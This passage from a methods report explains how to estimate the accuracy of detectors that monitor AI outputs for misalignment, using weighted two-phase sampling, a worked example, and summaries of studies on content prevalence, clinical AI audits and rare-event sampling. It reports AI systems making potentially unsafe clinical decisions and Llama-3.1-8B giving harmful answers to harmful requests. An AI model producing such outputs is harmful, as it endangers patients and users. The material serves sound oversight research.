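where h is again the 1, ½ or 0 points that a pair earns. Strictly, a pair's weight is one divided by the chance of selecting both outputs, which is wᵢwⱼ when the auditor draws them independently. For a detector with a fixed threshold,

weighted precision = (total weight of flagged cases) / (total weight of all flagged outputs).

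Both estimators require every output in the pool to have had a known, non-zero chance of being selected. If some kind of output had no chance of being selected, weighting the other outputs can't account for it. An assembled panel can't meet this requirement because the sampling fraction for its cases is unknown.

A nested panel can also fail. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) point out in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* that ordinary matching can leave unmatched controls with no chance of selection. In a prompt-matched panel, this happens to every aligned answer whose prompt produced no cases. Discarding answers with intermediate alignment scores likewise leaves them with no chance of selection.

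The weighted results also apply only to the pool. If the auditor wrote the prompts, the results describe answers to those prompts. To estimate performance in ordinary use, the auditor needs a random sample of real traffic, or a further weight for how often users send each kind of prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge reads a new pool of 10,000 answers and marks 60 as misaligned. People review all 60 and confirm 40. They also review a random 497 of the other 9,940 answers (1 in 20) and find two more misaligned answers. Statisticians call this a two-phase sample because the judge's quick mark on each answer in the first phase determines that answer's chance of slower human review in the second.

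| Judge's verdict | Answers | Reviewed | Weight | Cases found | Cases represented | Controls represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 60 | 60 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Not misaligned | 9,940 | 497 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **557** | | **42** | **80** | **9,920** |

The two extra cases represent about 40, so the judge may have found only half of the misaligned answers. This raises the estimated natural case share for traffic like this pool from 0.4% to 0.8%.

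That estimate is based on two observations. A 95% interval for the number of cases the judge missed is about 6 to 140, so the judge could have found between 22% and 87% of all cases, and the case share could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

The effect on the AUROC can be large, because the cases a judge misses may also be hard for the detector. Suppose the 40 cases that the judge found outscore 95% of the controls on average. A panel with only those cases would have an AUROC of 0.95, with a Hanley-McNeil interval of about 0.90 to 1.00. Now suppose the other two cases outscore 80% and 50% of the controls. The weighted AUROC is

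(40 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.50) / 80 = 0.80.

Simply adding the two cases to the panel without weights would have given 0.94, which hides most of the problem.

The weighted AUROC now depends heavily on a single answer. It would be 0.70 if the weaker of the two had outscored only 10% of the controls, and 0.90 if the reviewers had happened not to draw that answer. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the cases it is 80²/(40 × 1² + 2 × 20²), or about 7.6, so by this measure the 42 cases give less precision than eight equally weighted ones would. Using 7.6 cases in the Hanley-McNeil formula with the logit conversion gives an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.93.

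Even that interval is only a rough guide, because the effective sample size doesn't account for the heavily weighted cases also being the low-scoring ones. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this problem, since about 14% of resamples would include neither of the two cases and would give an estimate of 0.95.

Weighting matters just as much at a fixed threshold. Suppose the detector flags 30 of the 40 cases the judge found and neither of the other two cases. It also flags 8 of the 20 answers that people cleared and 5 of the 495 other controls.

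| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30/42 = 71% | 30/80 = 38% |
| False positive rate | 13/515 = 2.5% | 108/9,920 = 1.1% |
| Precision | 30/43 = 70% | 30/138 = 22% |

The unweighted false positive rate is too high because the cleared answers, which look misaligned, make up 4% of the reviewed controls but 0.2% of all controls in the pool. The unweighted precision is far too high because each of the five other false alarms represents 20 in the pool. Chance variation in that count of five alone would allow a precision from about 11% to 43%.

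### Choosing which unmarked answers to review

The auditor can use the judge's graded score to find more missed cases than a uniform 1-in-20 sample would. Suppose 440 of the 9,940 unmarked answers have alignment scores just above the cut-off, and they contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. With the same 497 reviews, the auditor could read half of these 440 and 277 of the remaining 9,500. The reviewers would then find about 15 missed cases on average instead of 2.

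Even with many more cases found, the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed cases would fall only from about 28 to 19. The ten cases hidden among the other 9,500 answers would each have a weight of 34 and would account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this kind of sampling every day to measure how much of what users see violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance. A language model then labels the sampled items, and weighting removes the effect of the risk score from the estimate.

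In three policy areas, the share of violations in samples drawn this way was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise the daily estimates are. Dobi and colleagues therefore simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights.

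When the simulated risk score was made progressively worse at recognising violations, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% and then 63% wider. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimates less precise without adding bias, so an auditor may use the detector under test to decide what to review, as long as low-scoring outputs keep a known chance of selection.

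Weighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If a labeller has sensitivity r and false positive rate f, the measured case share is

measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the true share. When p is 0.1%, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. Solving for p gives a standard correction, p = (measured share − f)/(r − f). In the worked example the judge marked 0.6% of answers, with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, and the correction recovers the 0.8%.

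Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f from a random part of the same weighted sample, because test items chosen for convenience could make both estimates wrong. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but as a rule of thumb they apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the worked example, f is a third of the measured share.

### Weighting clinical reviews back to the population

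*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited AI systems that made a series of decisions about a patient as test results arrived. A language-model judge labelled all 1,289 trajectories on three yes-or-no questions: whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, whether any earlier decision was clinically unacceptable, and whether any was potentially unsafe. The answers divided the trajectories into eight groups. The researchers sampled 300 trajectories, taking more from the groups with problems, but every sampled trajectory had a known selection probability. Three people with clinical backgrounds rated each decision, and senior physicians settled large disagreements.

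After weighting, 55.2% of the hospital trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The judge alone would have been misleading, because it rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with a weighted share of 23.5% from the clinical reviewers. The sample included trajectories that the judge had passed, so the correction accounts for harm the judge missed as well as for its false alarms.

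The intervals account for sampling error but not for disagreement about what counts as harm. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors and agreed little on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (kappa = 0.16). A different group of clinicians could therefore have produced quite different rates.

In the clinical-trial study described earlier, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a clinician also compared the system's explanations with those of two rivals. Each comparison used 16 patient-trial pairs, four from each of the study's four sampling groups. The main text gives unweighted results, and an appendix weights them to represent all 552 pairs. Weighting raised the system's win rate, counting ties as half a win, from 75.0% to 83.8% against one rival and lowered it from 90.6% to 88.0% against the other.

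The weighted intervals are hard to trust with only four pairs per group. On how completely the explanations covered the trial's criteria, the weighted result against the second rival was 54%, with a bootstrap interval from 54% to 54%. The system won four comparisons and tied twelve, and all four wins must have come from the same group. Outcomes therefore didn't vary within any group, so resampling within groups gives the same result every time, as it does under perfect separation. The same thing could happen to an auditor who finds two missed cases with identical scores.

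### Risk-matched sampling

Zhang, Mao and Wang propose a way to choose which controls receive an expensive score while keeping each control's chance of selection known. They consider a medical study in which researchers know everyone's outcome and basic characteristics, but can afford to measure a biomarker in only some people.

They first predict each person's risk from the cheap information and divide the cohort into three risk groups, with boundaries that put about a third of the cases in each. If cases are rare, they take all of them. They then draw controls from each risk group in proportion to its number of cases. This over-represents high-risk controls, but low-risk ones still have a known chance of being selected, so the weighted AUROC remains valid.

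A second step, calibration, uses the cheap risk score to correct for an unlucky sample:

calibrated AUROC = weighted AUROC + γ × (cheap score's AUROC in the whole cohort − its weighted AUROC in the sample),

where γ reflects how closely the two scores' pairwise comparisons agree. If the sample happens to make the cheap score look too good, it has probably flattered the expensive one too, and the correction lowers the estimate.

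In simulations with 10,000 people, of whom 600 had the costly measurement, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary weighted case-control sampling. The ordinary method's AUROC estimate had 3.1 to 5.0 times the variance of this method's when 8% of people had the outcome, but only 1.6 to 1.9 times when 3% did. Most of the advantage didn't depend on the matching, because sampling proportionally from the same risk groups and then calibrating did almost as well. Risk matching helped more with estimating how strongly the biomarker was associated with the outcome.

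They also applied the method to 1,998 patients in Taiwan with precancerous lesions of the mouth, about 3.2% of whom developed cancer. The costly measurement was a severity score from a biopsy. Every patient had a score, but the researchers hid the scores of everyone outside samples of 280 and 500 patients. The AUROC estimate was up to 1.35 times as efficient as with ordinary case-control sampling, which corresponds to a standard error about 14% smaller.

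For an audit, that gain is useful but limited. It would probably be even smaller at a case share of 0.8%, because the number of cases then limits precision, and choosing better controls doesn't add cases. The design also assumes that everyone's true outcome is already known. An auditor has the judge's verdict on every answer but a reliable label only for the answers people reviewed, so risk matching can't replace the search for missed cases.

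### Generating more of the rare outputs

All of these designs need a pool that contains some cases. If one answer in 100,000 is misaligned, a pool of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted-ensemble sampling from physical simulations. This method changes how the auditor generates the pool.

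The program starts many answers to one prompt and pauses them at set points. It groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. It then copies answers in small, likely groups several times and drops some from large, unlikely groups, so that each group gets about the same number of continuations.

Suppose 100 unfinished answers have a weight of 0.01 each, and five of them look promising. The promising group has a total weight of 0.05 and the other group 0.95. If each group gets 50 continuations, each continuation has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001 in the promising group and 0.95/50 = 0.019 in the other. A promising answer gets ten continuations on average, with a combined weight of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, the same as its original weight. If five continuations in the promising group are misaligned and none in the other group are, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.001 =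 0.5%.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, because the program always generates text with the original model and preserves each group's total weight. But bad grouping makes the estimate less precise. For example, a single misaligned answer from the unpromising group would add 0.019 to the estimate, nearly four times as much as the other five together.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model. The rare event was a story that a classifier scored as toxic. For one prompt, they estimated a rate of 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000 by directly sampling about a million stories. The table shows results from 40 runs of 14,336 samples with different ways of grouping. An efficiency above 1 means the method needs fewer samples than direct sampling for the same precision.

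| Grouping of unfinished stories | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Model's activations at the latest token (layer 3), then toxicity score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Model's activations averaged over all tokens (layer 4), then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

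The toxicity score worked badly as the only guide, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will continue. The activations were more informative at that stage, but using them requires access to the model's internals, which auditors of commercial models often don't have.

Even the best version would need about 415,000 stories to bring the standard error down to 30% of the rate, roughly half the 900,000 that direct sampling would need. Its results also varied between runs by more than the rate it was estimating. Its mean is close to the reference value of 1.24 per 100,000, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories in a million and has a standard error of about 28%.

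A high yield of rare outputs can also be misleading. When the toxicity score alone guided sampling, 97.3% of the finished samples were toxic, yet the estimate was less precise than with direct sampling. Many of those stories presumably began with the same few openings. An auditor who uses such outputs as cases should keep their weights and treat stories that share an opening as related, like several answers to one prompt.

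On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method helped most with the rarest behaviour. For a request about illegal goods, the rate of harmful answers estimated by direct sampling was 0.25%, while 0.61% of the method's samples were harmful. For a hateful request with a rate of 3.79%, only 2.33% of the method's samples were harmful, so direct sampling would have found more cases. Each result comes from only five runs.

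The method also has an advantage if the auditor later changes the labelling rule. Competing methods alter the model's output distribution to produce more of the target behaviour, then correct for the change. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Two of these competing methods then underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the weighted-ensemble versions guided by activations stayed within about 2% of the reference.

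### A second sample without enrichment

Weighted-ensemble sampling estimates how often a behaviour occurs in answers to one prompt. It is poorly suited to measuring a detector's false positives, because it shifts sampling away from the ordinary answers that produce most of them. The two-phase sample has a similar weakness. In the worked example, the precision estimate depends mostly on only five heavily weighted false positives.

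A plain random sample of new outputs is better for this purpose. The auditor fixes the threshold in advance, scores every output in the sample, and has people review only those the detector flags. The auditor needs no weights because every output had the same chance of selection.

Suppose the detector in the worked example scores 20,000 new answers. If its true rates match the weighted estimates, it will flag about 276 answers, of which 60 are misaligned. Precision would still be 22%, but its interval would narrow from 11%–43% to about 17%–27%. The false positive rate would be 1.1%, with an interval of about 0.9% to 1.2%. The auditor doesn't know exactly how many of the unflagged answers are aligned, but misaligned answers are so rare that this makes almost no difference to the false positive rate.

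Reviewing 276 answers at $2 each costs $552. Scoring 20,000 answers costs little if the detector is a probe, but it costs $100,000 at the $5 per score assumed earlier. With an expensive detector, the auditor might settle for scoring 2,000 answers, which would produce about 22 false alarms and an interval for the false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 1.7%.

This sample can't measure sensitivity, because nobody reads the roughly 100 misaligned answers that the detector didn't flag. Direct sampling could measure it only if people reviewed all 20,000 answers, which would cost $40,000. The auditor therefore needs the weighted two-phase sample to estimate sensitivity and the AUROC, and reviewing more of the answers that the judge passed would improve those estimates most.
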